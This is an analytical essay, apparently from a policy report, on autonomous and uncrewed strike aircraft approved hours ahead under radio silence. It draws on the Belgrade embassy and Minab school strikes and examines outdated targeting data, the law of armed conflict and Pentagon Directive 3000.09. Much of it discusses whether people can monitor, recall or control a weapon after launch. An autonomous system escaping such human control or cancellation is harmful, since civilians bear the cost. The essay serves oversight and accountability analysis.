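On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was a few hundred metres away. The New York Times (2026) attributes the mistake to outdated maps and poor tradecraft, and says military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

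Outdated data explains part of this. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, and the databases meant to prevent strikes on it still gave its old address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years" because his staff was spread thin. But the CIA had also used an unreliable method to locate the arms agency, so the approval was wrong from the start, and a decision made from the same file five minutes before release would have killed the same people.

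Tenet also described an intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the right one and, before the strike, raised this with staff working on the campaign. The officer had the right information, or nearly, but it didn't reach anyone who would act on it, and the mission went ahead.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and Iranian state media give a higher figure. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials plan to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Public information about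 the cause comes mainly from anonymous officials and satellite pictures.

Satellite pictures are the firmest evidence of the change. The bombed girls' school was in a building that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times, a fence went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Pictures from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of that network's reporting. The school had also been visible on the internet for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

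The age of the targeting information is less certain. In March The New York Times reported a preliminary American finding that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building a military target. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes a CNN report from July that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school.

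These figures can describe different things, since a database label can be older than the picture attached to it. But an image from 2019 should have shown the school, because the separating walls were finished by 2017 and a commercial picture from 2018 shows the football pitch. Either the image was older than officials said, or it showed the school and nobody recognized it. In the second case, the age of the data alone does not explain the mistake.

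American analysts had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, NDTV reports from an investigation by Bloomberg. The target system also carried warnings that some records were years out of date, and a senior officer had to approve any such target before it went on the list, according to Antena 3. Commanders approved them anyway, for the sake of "expediency", two sources told CNN in a report that KEYT carried. According to a July 2026 letter released by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the school had been on lists of verified targets.

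Staff hurrying to update thousands of records began with mobile targets and those they thought most dangerous to American forces. This made sense because a missile launcher seen yesterday could have moved. Fixed sites came last, and many went unchecked. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that analysts designate buildings years ahead and may not look at them again until a strike is under consideration. The check before a strike can therefore be the first in years, and at Minab the rush to war left less time for it.

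A small rate of change adds up over such periods. Suppose that each year one in 500 buildings on a target list becomes something nobody should attack. After ten years without a check, about 20 in every 1,000 would have changed in this way. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

Accounts differ on how much software contributed. In March officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human. Sources later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, expecting it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. In both the Times and Bloomberg accounts, the data were old and nobody checked them well enough.

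The Minab strike shows that a recent approval is worth little if the facts behind it are old. The approval was probably days old at most, and the missile's flight added no more than a few hours, but the target's label had been wrong for about a decade. A Tomahawk can receive new orders in flight, but people have to know of a reason to send them.

### Would a pilot have noticed?

Defenders of approval before launch can point out that the person who releases a weapon often knows no more than the people who planned the strike. When a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, its bombs steered by satellite navigation to the coordinates in the crew's orders. From high above the city at night, the crew could not have seen that the building was an embassy. An uncrewed jet under radio silence would have done no worse with the same coordinates.

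A clear view of the target helps only if there is time to act on it. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15 used the picture from a missile's camera to steer it towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge moments before impact, too late for the crew to divert the missile. They then fired a second missile at the far end of the bridge and hit the train again.

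People can also misidentify a target after watching it for hours. In August 2021, American drone operators in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a member of Islamic State. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The video was current and the decision was minutes old, but the operators kept interpreting what they saw to fit what they already believed.

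The reply is right about many strikes, especially those on fixed sites with weapons that fly to coordinates. It is weaker for the mobile radar, because a pilot or remote operator who sees a column of tents and carts beside the radar can hold fire, go round for another look or ask whether anyone expected people there. Armed forces sometimes publish videos of crews calling off an attack because civilians have appeared. But they choose which videos to release, and none seems to publish what share of strikes crews call off, so the size of the pilot's advantage is unknown. Separate figures for fixed and mobile targets would make it easier to judge.

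Pilots also keep the advantage of being able to understand an unexpected message, such as news of a ceasefire, and work out what to do about it.

### What the aircraft can check for itself

An uncrewed jet's own sensors make up for part of the delay, because at 02:00 they are likely to give it a more recent picture than headquarters has. The table shows which of the changes the jet could detect by itself and which would have to reach it as a message on the receive-only link.

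| Change since the approval | Could the jet's sensors reveal it? | Could a message correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target has moved | Usually, if it is still in the search area | Yes, if someone has tracked it |
| The target's use has changed | Seldom, and only if it looks different outside | Yes, if someone has noticed |
| Civilians have arrived | Sometimes, if they are in the open | Yes, if someone is watching |
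| The need has lapsed | No | Yes |
| A ceasefire has begun | No | Yes |

Sensors do best with the first row of the table, where the target has moved. A jet that finds an empty field can go home, so old intelligence about a mobile target's position leads to a wasted flight more often than a death. The worse outcome is that the jet finds something else that fits the target's description and strikes it.

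Planners could also give the jet a reference picture of a fixed site and have the software hold fire if the scene has changed. Land-attack Tomahawks have long compared camera images with stored ones, though they do it to correct their course. At Minab, a check against a picture from 2013 might have caught the new fence and the sports field, but a check against one from 2019 would have passed because the school was already there. A match means only that the site looks the same as in the reference picture, not that the building in the picture was military. The threshold is also hard to set, because if parked cars or snow count as a change, many jets will turn back unnecessarily and planners will be tempted to loosen the check.

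Much of the remedy is on the ground, where people can still question a target. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven a way to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that this had already turned up some anomalies. According to NDTV, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and having people review anything odd. This might catch a school with its own website, but it would help less with a clinic that opened last week or a house where a family has taken in relatives.

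A correction that arrives after take-off doesn't help if the jet doesn't receive it. An attacker must cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes, but a jet under radio silence can't act on information that only headquarters has.

Planners could also limit the age of the intelligence behind a strike. The usual limits on area, time and target class do not do this, because the time window limits only the age of the approval. An air force could attach to each target the time it was last observed and have the software refuse to fire once that observation is too old, perhaps after two hours for a radar on a truck and some weeks for a bunker. The time would have to be when the picture was taken. If it were when an officer marked the record as verified, a hurried staff could make ten-year-old data look new with one click.

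## Does the law of armed conflict allow an attack to be decided hours ahead?

The law of armed conflict does not limit the time between a decision to attack and the strike. Long before uncrewed aircraft existed, armies fired artillery to timetables they had written days earlier. But the law also imposes duties that last until the weapon lands, and radio silence makes some of them hard to perform. Lawyers disagree about whether planners can perform them in advance, by limiting the area, time and target class, or whether somebody must still be able to change the decision.

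### The rules and the states they bind

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, Ukraine, China and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not joined either, so the treaty does not apply between the main parties to the Iran war of 2026.

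States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, the rules that states accept as binding through their general practice. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the treaty's rules on air attacks against land targets are also custom, partly because aircraft, missiles and artillery can now do the same job against the same target. The United States accepts the core of these rules, including the duties to spare civilians and take feasible precautions, but differs on some details. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), an article by two American military lawyers, reports that Washington accepts the treaty's definition of a military objective but extends it to things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports.

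Article 49 of the treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The commander's approval at 20:00 in the invented mission harms nobody, so it is a decision about an attack, not the attack itself. It is less clear when the attack begins. The official commentary of 1987 reports a general feeling among the negotiators that laying a mine becomes an attack once the mine directly endangers someone. On that reasoning, the jet's attack has begun by the time it is searching the valley with weapons ready to fire, even if it has not yet launched a missile.

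Under Article 52, attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy air-defence radar nearly always qualifies. Article 51 prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and, under the rule of proportionality, attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

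Because the rule concerns expected harm, a commander's legal position depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time of the decision. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects to kill five civilians but unpredictably kills fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive relative to the expected advantage. This helps a commander who approves a strike early, but only if the commander allowed at 20:00 for what could change by 02:00.

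Under the precautions in Article 57, attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and drop the plan if the expected harm is excessive. These duties clearly bind the people in the invented mission who chose the radar, drew the boundary and approved the strike.

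When Britain joined the treaty, it defined feasible as "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time". Both military and humanitarian considerations count. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that if a drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, the attacker must use it unless the risk to the drone outweighs the gain in identification or other operations need the drone more. The standard differs slightly for fighting at sea or in the air, where Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions, according to the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert manual on the law of cyber warfare. The feasibility standard applies when a jet under radio silence attacks a radar on land.

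### A duty to cancel when nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) is the hardest rule to follow when an aircraft flies under radio silence. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm may be excessive. The rule doesn't specify who must cancel the attack or to whom the facts must become apparent, and it doesn't include the word "feasible". *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, explains that the standards differ among the duties in Article 57.

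The ICRC casebook pairs this duty with Rule 19 of the organization's study of customary law, under which each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel. The United States therefore has a slightly looser duty on paper than Germany, but the difference is small in practice because nobody can cancel an attack when that is physically impossible.

In a crewed aircraft, the duty falls mainly on the crew. According to the 1987 commentary, the rule applies primarily to the people who carry out an attack, but also to those who plan it. With no crew on board, the duty has to fall on people at headquarters. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel. In a talk published by IIHL (2021), the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, the speaker similarly described precautions as a duty on people with authority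 and practical capability, which usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it.

Suppose an analyst sees the refugees in a satellite picture at 01:10, while the receive-only link still works, but doesn't know about the mission because air forces keep such flights secret. Perhaps no individual has broken the rule, but the air force can hardly claim constant care if it sent out a silent aircraft without assigning anyone to connect new information with the flight. A duty officer who knows every silent mission and can recall each of them would be an easy precaution.

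On the British reading, nobody breaks the duty to cancel if jamming blocks the recall, because nobody has the practical possibility of cancelling the attack. If no one looks at the valley after 20:00, the facts that would require cancelling it never become apparent.

The jet's sensors might register shapes under tarpaulins at 02:00, but that is probably not enough for the facts to "become apparent" in the legal sense. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the rules on attack bind people, and a weapon cannot have obligations. The planners can still be at fault. If they could have set the software to hold fire when it detected such shapes but did not, they may have failed to take a feasible precaution.

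If the duty to cancel an attack were the only duty, a force could avoid it by not watching the target. The planning duties mostly prevent this, because Article 57 also covers the choice of "means and methods", and flying under radio silence is such a choice.

### When the attacker chose the silence

If the jet's receiver is jammed at 01:30, nobody can reach it, and the law does not require people to do the impossible. But they could have chosen a mission at 20:00 that kept a link open, so they have to justify the radio silence as they would any other choice of weapon or tactic.

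Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend autonomous weapons, give a fairly strict test for when the law forbids using one. An autonomous weapon is unlawful if it can be expected to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, and using the human-controlled one would neither lower the chance of success nor put its operator at significant risk. A planner could apply the same test by comparing a jet under radio silence with one that transmits, with a crewed bomber, or with waiting a day until a drone can watch the target area.

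The answer depends on the enemy's defences. The risk of detection is a good reason for radio silence near a modern air-defence network, but a weak one where the enemy has few receivers and silence is merely routine. The aircraft's survival counts as a military consideration, but losing an uncrewed jet costs money and not a pilot's life, so commanders can reasonably accept more risk to it to protect civilians.

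NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo is a useful comparison. To protect their crews, commanders kept most aircraft above the reach of many Serbian weapons, where vehicles were harder to identify. On 14 April, American aircraft bombed a convoy of Kosovo Albanian refugees near Djakovica after the pilots mistook it for a military one. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that flying lower would have made the mistake easier to avoid. But it found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the enemy's air defences and recommended no criminal investigation.

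Radio silence is likely to be treated the same way, as a tactic that is generally lawful but needs a justification each time. Under a sensible rule from military lawyers, a crew that cannot verify a target without too much danger should not attack if there is a real risk to civilians and nobody on its own side is in immediate danger. The rule suits an uncrewed aircraft under radio silence just as well, and a planner can apply it on the ground.

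### How the duties apply to each kind of approval

For a fixed site, people can do most of what the law requires before take-off. They can identify the building, estimate the harm an attack would do around it and check what it is used for. If they break the law, it will probably be by failing to check properly. An officer who approves a target despite a warning that its record is out of date, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike, will struggle to show that they did everything feasible. If a satellite can photograph the site at 00:30 and a message can still reach the jet, the duty to verify probably includes taking and checking that picture.

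Attacking a chosen mobile target raises more problems of proportionality than of distinction. If the jet attacks a different enemy radar of the same model near the last known position, it has still attacked a military objective. But staff estimated the civilian harm for the places where they expected the chosen radar, so the estimate may not apply in other places. It remains valid if the approval covers only those places and makes the jet return if the radar is elsewhere.

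The law is least settled when a commander approves attacks on a class of target within an area. Lawyers who accept a class as a "specific" military objective can argue that the attack becomes specific when the sensor locks onto a particular radar. On the stricter reading, a person has to direct the attack at a particular target, so approving an attack on any radar in an area is not enough.

Doubt also matters more here. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Schmitt and Thurnher think doubt bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. The law sets no percentage, but a commander who knows that more than half of the software's matches will be civilian trucks, as in the busy area of the earlier example, could hardly call the attack reasonable.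 Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that where no civilians are present, even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may be lawful if its users can confine it to that place and, arguably, to a limited time.

For proportionality, Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people set a maximum civilian harm for each type of target in advance. They think one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because a target's military value changes, the limit has to be very cautious or adjustable. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so a number of expected civilian deaths that was lawful early on can become excessive later. A commander should not launch an aircraft under radio silence if its limit is out of date.

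### Can people use their discretion in advance?

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reject deciding attacks in advance. They treat modern war as a use of state power over individuals, comparable to the power of a government office. Administrative law requires officials to consider each case on its merits and prohibits them from committing to a decision in advance, whatever the facts of the case. Lieblich and Benvenisti call a decision made that way "bound discretion" and consider it arbitrary.

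In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented to government experts in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) reads the "constant care" in Article 57 as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger. He argues that people whose lives are at stake deserve consideration as individuals, and that nobody can foresee enough of a war to decide well without constant adjustment. A strike on refugees who arrived after the approval would neither consider them as individuals nor adjust to their arrival.

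He also answers the claim that the programmer or commander has already exercised discretion. He argues that commanders who can't predict what the weapon will do have not really decided, and that a weapon they can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's standards. If they can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous at all. Having the weapon freeze when a situation becomes too complex isn't enough either, since recognizing complexity also takes discretion.

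Schmitt and Thurnher give the main reply. They agree that proportionality and doubt need human judgment and that software won't supply it for the foreseeable future. But in their view the law does not fix when people must exercise that judgment. They say people exercise it when they set the thresholds, and above all when a commander who understands the weapon orders it into a particular place at a particular time. The software then works like a subordinate under rules of engagement, and disengages when a threshold is passed. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, has likewise argued that planners can take the required precautions beforehand if they confine the search closely enough. In a later chapter, Thurnher grants that the precautions raise valid concerns but expects autonomous weapons to be lawful in many circumstances.

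Cruise missiles are the usual precedent. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, an American air-launched missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 800 km/h, it would take four hours to fly that far, as long as the invented jet's flight. It is weak evidence of what states accept, because it carried a nuclear warhead and was never fired in war. The conventional Tomahawk is better evidence, because the United States has fired it in combat since 1991 and nobody could redirect it in flight until a new version entered service in 2004. Governments protested about some of the targets, but apparently not because the missiles could not be recalled.

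Cruise missiles are a strong precedent for approving a strike on a fixed site hours ahead. If people may launch a missile that they can't stop at a building two hours away, it is hard to see why an uncrewed jet that bombs the same building needs a different rule. This precedent gives little support for approving a class of targets, because the people who launch a cruise missile know which object it will hit. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, and loitering munitions such as the Harpy are closer precedents for that. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts both among the weapons that already fit a broad definition of autonomous weapons. However, anti-radiation missiles usually fly for minutes, and there is less public evidence of how states have used munitions that search for long periods.

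Lieblich's test also depends on whether the trigger is the launch or the weapon's release. If it is the launch, as with a missile, the commander who sends the jet has used discretion up to the last moment. If it is the release at 02:00, nobody has done so. Treating the launch as the trigger seems right for a fixed site, because nothing is left to choose after take-off. It is much less convincing for a class of targets, because the choice of an individual radar comes hours later.

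The claim that war resembles administration is weakest for missions that need radio silence. Lieblich bases it on wars in which a strong military fights armed groups among civilians whom no functioning state protects, but an air force keeps radio silence mainly against a state with its own radars, receivers and missiles. He extends the argument to such wars partly by pointing to soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, since somebody must judge whether a person is still a threat. That would include a radar crew that surrenders. He acknowledges that the treaty does not refer directly to administrative law, so courts would have to accept a new reading of "constant care".

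Even administrative law allows some decisions to be made in advance. Lieblich cites the English case *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, in which a ministry refused grants for equipment costing less than £25 an item. The judges allowed such a rule as long as the ministry would listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, a strike under radio silence seems easier to defend if the aircraft has a working receive-only link and an officer is ready to recall it than if nobody can stop it. Lieblich could still object that the officer does not see the particular people at risk.

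Another reply is that orders also limit soldiers' discretion. A gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters does not reconsider the whole decision, and soldiers are legally expected to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders. But a gunner can refuse such an order, which the jet cannot do. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) extends this point to attacks on lawful targets, which the law of war permits but does not require. People can therefore show restraint when no rule demands it, whereas software attacks whenever its conditions are met unless planners have written that restraint in.

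The case for keeping a person near the trigger also has limits. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1994 two American F-15s flew close past two American helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. But they concede that the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's limits, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They add that commanders who expect jamming should recognize that the launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgment. Both sides regard long delays as a problem, but they disagree over whether time makes an attack unlawful in principle.

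### How large an area and how long a search can one attack cover?

If a jet may hit four radars over several hours, a lawyer can call the mission one attack or four, and the choice affects the proportionality assessment. Suppose three of the radars are in open country and the fourth is in a village, where a strike would probably kill five civilians. If the mission is one attack, the commander weighs the five deaths against the value of destroying all four radars. If it is four attacks, the commander weighs them against the value of destroying the fourth radar alone, and that strike may be unlawful.

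Britain and several other states declared that they would measure military advantage by the attack as a whole, not by isolated parts of it. That supports adding up the advantage from destroying each radar. But Article 51 also prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one target. Even if the strikes count as a single attack, planners have to avoid civilian deaths where feasible, which they could do here by excluding the village from the area.

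The treaty gives no limit in square kilometres or hours. States have set such limits in separate agreements when they wanted them. A 1996 protocol on mines, for example, requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days. No comparable figure exists for aircraft that search for their targets, and 30 days would be far too long for them.

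A workable test is whether the civilian-harm estimate made at 20:00 holds for every place and time at which the jet may fire. Staff can make such an estimate for a 20-minute search of an empty valley, but not for a night-long search of a whole province, because they don't know who will be where. In that case nobody has judged proportionality for the strike that takes place, even if the mission is called one attack.

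### Who answers for it afterwards?

A court would usually look first at the approving commander. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the people who launch, program or adjust the weapon remain fully responsible for proportionality. A commander who sends a jet with imprecise weapons to hunt in a city, where excessive harm is reasonably likely, breaks the proportionality rule by approving the mission, even if the software picked the individual target.

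This is responsibility for one's own order. Command responsibility, which public debate often confuses with it, makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates. It applies if the commander failed to prevent or punish the crimes and knew of them or, under the stricter version in the statute of the International Criminal Court, should have known. A person must have committed a crime, and an aircraft can't, so nobody is liable on this ground merely because the jet hit the wrong thing. Command responsibility would apply if planners kept deliberately loading wider areas than the commander had approved, and the commander found out and did nothing. *Meaningful human command* uses the term more loosely, for the answerability of people who direct autonomous systems, so readers have to check which meaning a text uses.

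Criminal liability also requires a guilty state of mind. The court's statute covers people who intentionally attack civilians, or who launch an attack knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive. Lawyers generally read the Protocol's word "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. A planner who swaps two digits in a coordinate may face military discipline, but probably not a war crimes trial. A planner or technician who knowingly loads a plainly criminal plan cannot use the commander's signature as a defense, because the law requires people to disobey manifestly unlawful orders.

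Developers are harder to hold legally responsible. An engineer who trains a poor recognition model years before a war rarely intends an unlawful attack. An engineer who hides test results showing that the software attacks civilian trucks is easier to hold responsible, especially if the commander relied on false results. Injured people may find it difficult to sue the company, since American courts, for instance, give considerable protection to contractors who build to government specifications.

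The state also has a duty to review new weapons, under Article 36 of the Protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that reviewers consider a weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse, and leave proportionality to the commander in each attack. A significant modification needs a new review. Retraining the recognition software should count as one if it changes what the aircraft will attack, because otherwise an air force could fly a weapon that no lawyer has examined.

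The state is also responsible for the acts of its armed forces, whatever any individual intended, so it is the easiest party to hold legally liable, though getting it to pay may be harder. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid 4.5 million dollars to the victims and their families and 28 million for the building. The committee that reviewed the Kosovo campaign thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because another agency had supplied the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

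## What do national policies and treaty drafts require when nobody can intervene?

The law of armed conflict does not specify how late in a strike a person must still be able to stop it, but governments can set stricter rules for their own forces or agree on them in a treaty. The United States has the most detailed public policy. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade working on rules for autonomous weapons in general. For an aircraft under radio silence, the main question is whether people can comply with these rules before take-off or need a working link during the flight.

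### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on developing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though they may track and steer themselves to those targets.

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Under that rule, a jet that lost its link at 01:30 could still attack the radar its commander had chosen, but it could not choose another one to attack.

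The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. The omission looks like a loosened restriction, though officials played down the revision. In the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense.

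A close comparison of the 2012 and 2023 versions mostly supports them. The 2012 rule let senior officials approve a weapon that broke it, so it was never an absolute ban. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to operate as an autonomous weapon. A jet meant to choose its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it needs the review.

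The change removed a requirement that testers could check by cutting the link and watching what the aircraft did. The new wording depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If developers want an aircraft to hold fire without a link, but a software fault lets it go on choosing targets, that design would have broken an explicit rule in 2012. Now it falls under the general duty to make failures less likely and less harmful, and the 2023 glossary adds that this duty does not mean "never engaging targets".

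The old sentence also fit radio silence poorly. It covered degraded or lost communications, which describes jamming or a broken radio. A commander who switched off the transmitter on purpose could have argued that communications had not been lost.

### Why a target class needs senior review

The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. An official could therefore have argued that all radars of one model in a valley were a group the operator had selected, and that the weapon was semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary rules this out by defining a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excluding a general class or type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

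A jet sent to a fixed site is therefore semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the individual target, while one sent to find any radar of a certain model is autonomous, no matter how small the search area or how short the time window.

A chosen mobile target is harder to classify. The directive treats homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the target is a radar that somebody saw ten minutes earlier, tactics could plausibly achieve this. If the last sighting is nine hours old, the seeker may find a different radar of the same model. The same aircraft with the same order could therefore be semi-autonomous when the intelligence is fresh and autonomous in practice when it is old. The directive has no rule on the age of intelligence that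 would settle this.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they verify that the weapon keeps to the intended time frame and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

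They also verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2023 the Pentagon added that this judgment takes place "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The addition favours approval before launch, because the commander of a silent mission exercises judgment during planning. A reviewer could accept the work done by 20:00 as the required human judgment. But "employment" also covers the use of the weapon after planning, and the directive never defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains the standard as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. People can make all four decisions before take-off if they know the specific target, but if they approve only a class of target, they can only set limits on where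 and when the weapon strikes.

The officials approve the weapon rather than each mission, so once the jet is in service, nobody in Washington has to review a strike that a commander approves at 20:00. But the directive requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Regional commanders may not use a weapon outside its approval, so a commander whose target list has run short cannot switch a semi-autonomous jet to hunting a class of targets that evening.

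The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver paragraph has no such exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. An air force at war could therefore use a class-hunting jet without the three signatures.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. It defines these as weapons designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. An aircraft under radio silence does not fit that definition because its operator cannot see that an engagement has begun or that something has gone wrong.

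Even with supervision, the strike on the radar would not be exempt. The exemption covers only the defence of bases, crewed platforms and deployed uncrewed vehicles, and only against objects, not people. Flying for four hours to destroy a radar behind enemy lines is not defence in that sense.

### Stop or get new input

The directive requires a weapon that cannot finish its engagement within the intended limits to either stop or get operator input. An aircraft under radio silence cannot ask for input, so it has to stop. The 2012 version required the weapon to "seek" input, and the 2023 version requires it to "obtain" input, which is a little stricter because an unanswered request is not enough.

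Other parts of the directive are harder to follow under radio silence. The equipment people use to control a weapon must give them "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A silent jet gives no feedback between take-off and landing. The Pentagon could answer that this requirement applies to the console's design, and that the console shows the aircraft's status whenever there is a link. The directive sets no limit on how long the console may go without a status update.

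The directive also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle does not require a person to do this, so software that holds fire when the aircraft's position becomes too uncertain might satisfy it. But software usually cannot detect that it has mistaken a truck for a radar, and in that case someone would have to stop the aircraft.

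Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidance on monitoring. A 2021 memo set out tenets for responsible AI that stress "real-time monitoring", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, some of them weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four described requirements that did not match the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve.

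### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to issue it, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review every year, whereas the previous revision took more than ten years.

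As far as press reports show, no new version had become public by early December. In late July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, as it did when it approved its revised targeting doctrine in April, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Until a new text is published, the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy.

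The memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which developers and planners can do before launch. Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. If that applies to each flight, a jet under radio silence is not controllable. If it applies over a system's working life, the jet could be controllable, because people can study the results after landing and correct the software for the next mission. The second reading fits the wording better, since the memorandum requires agencies to adopt AI that is "designed to be" controllable.

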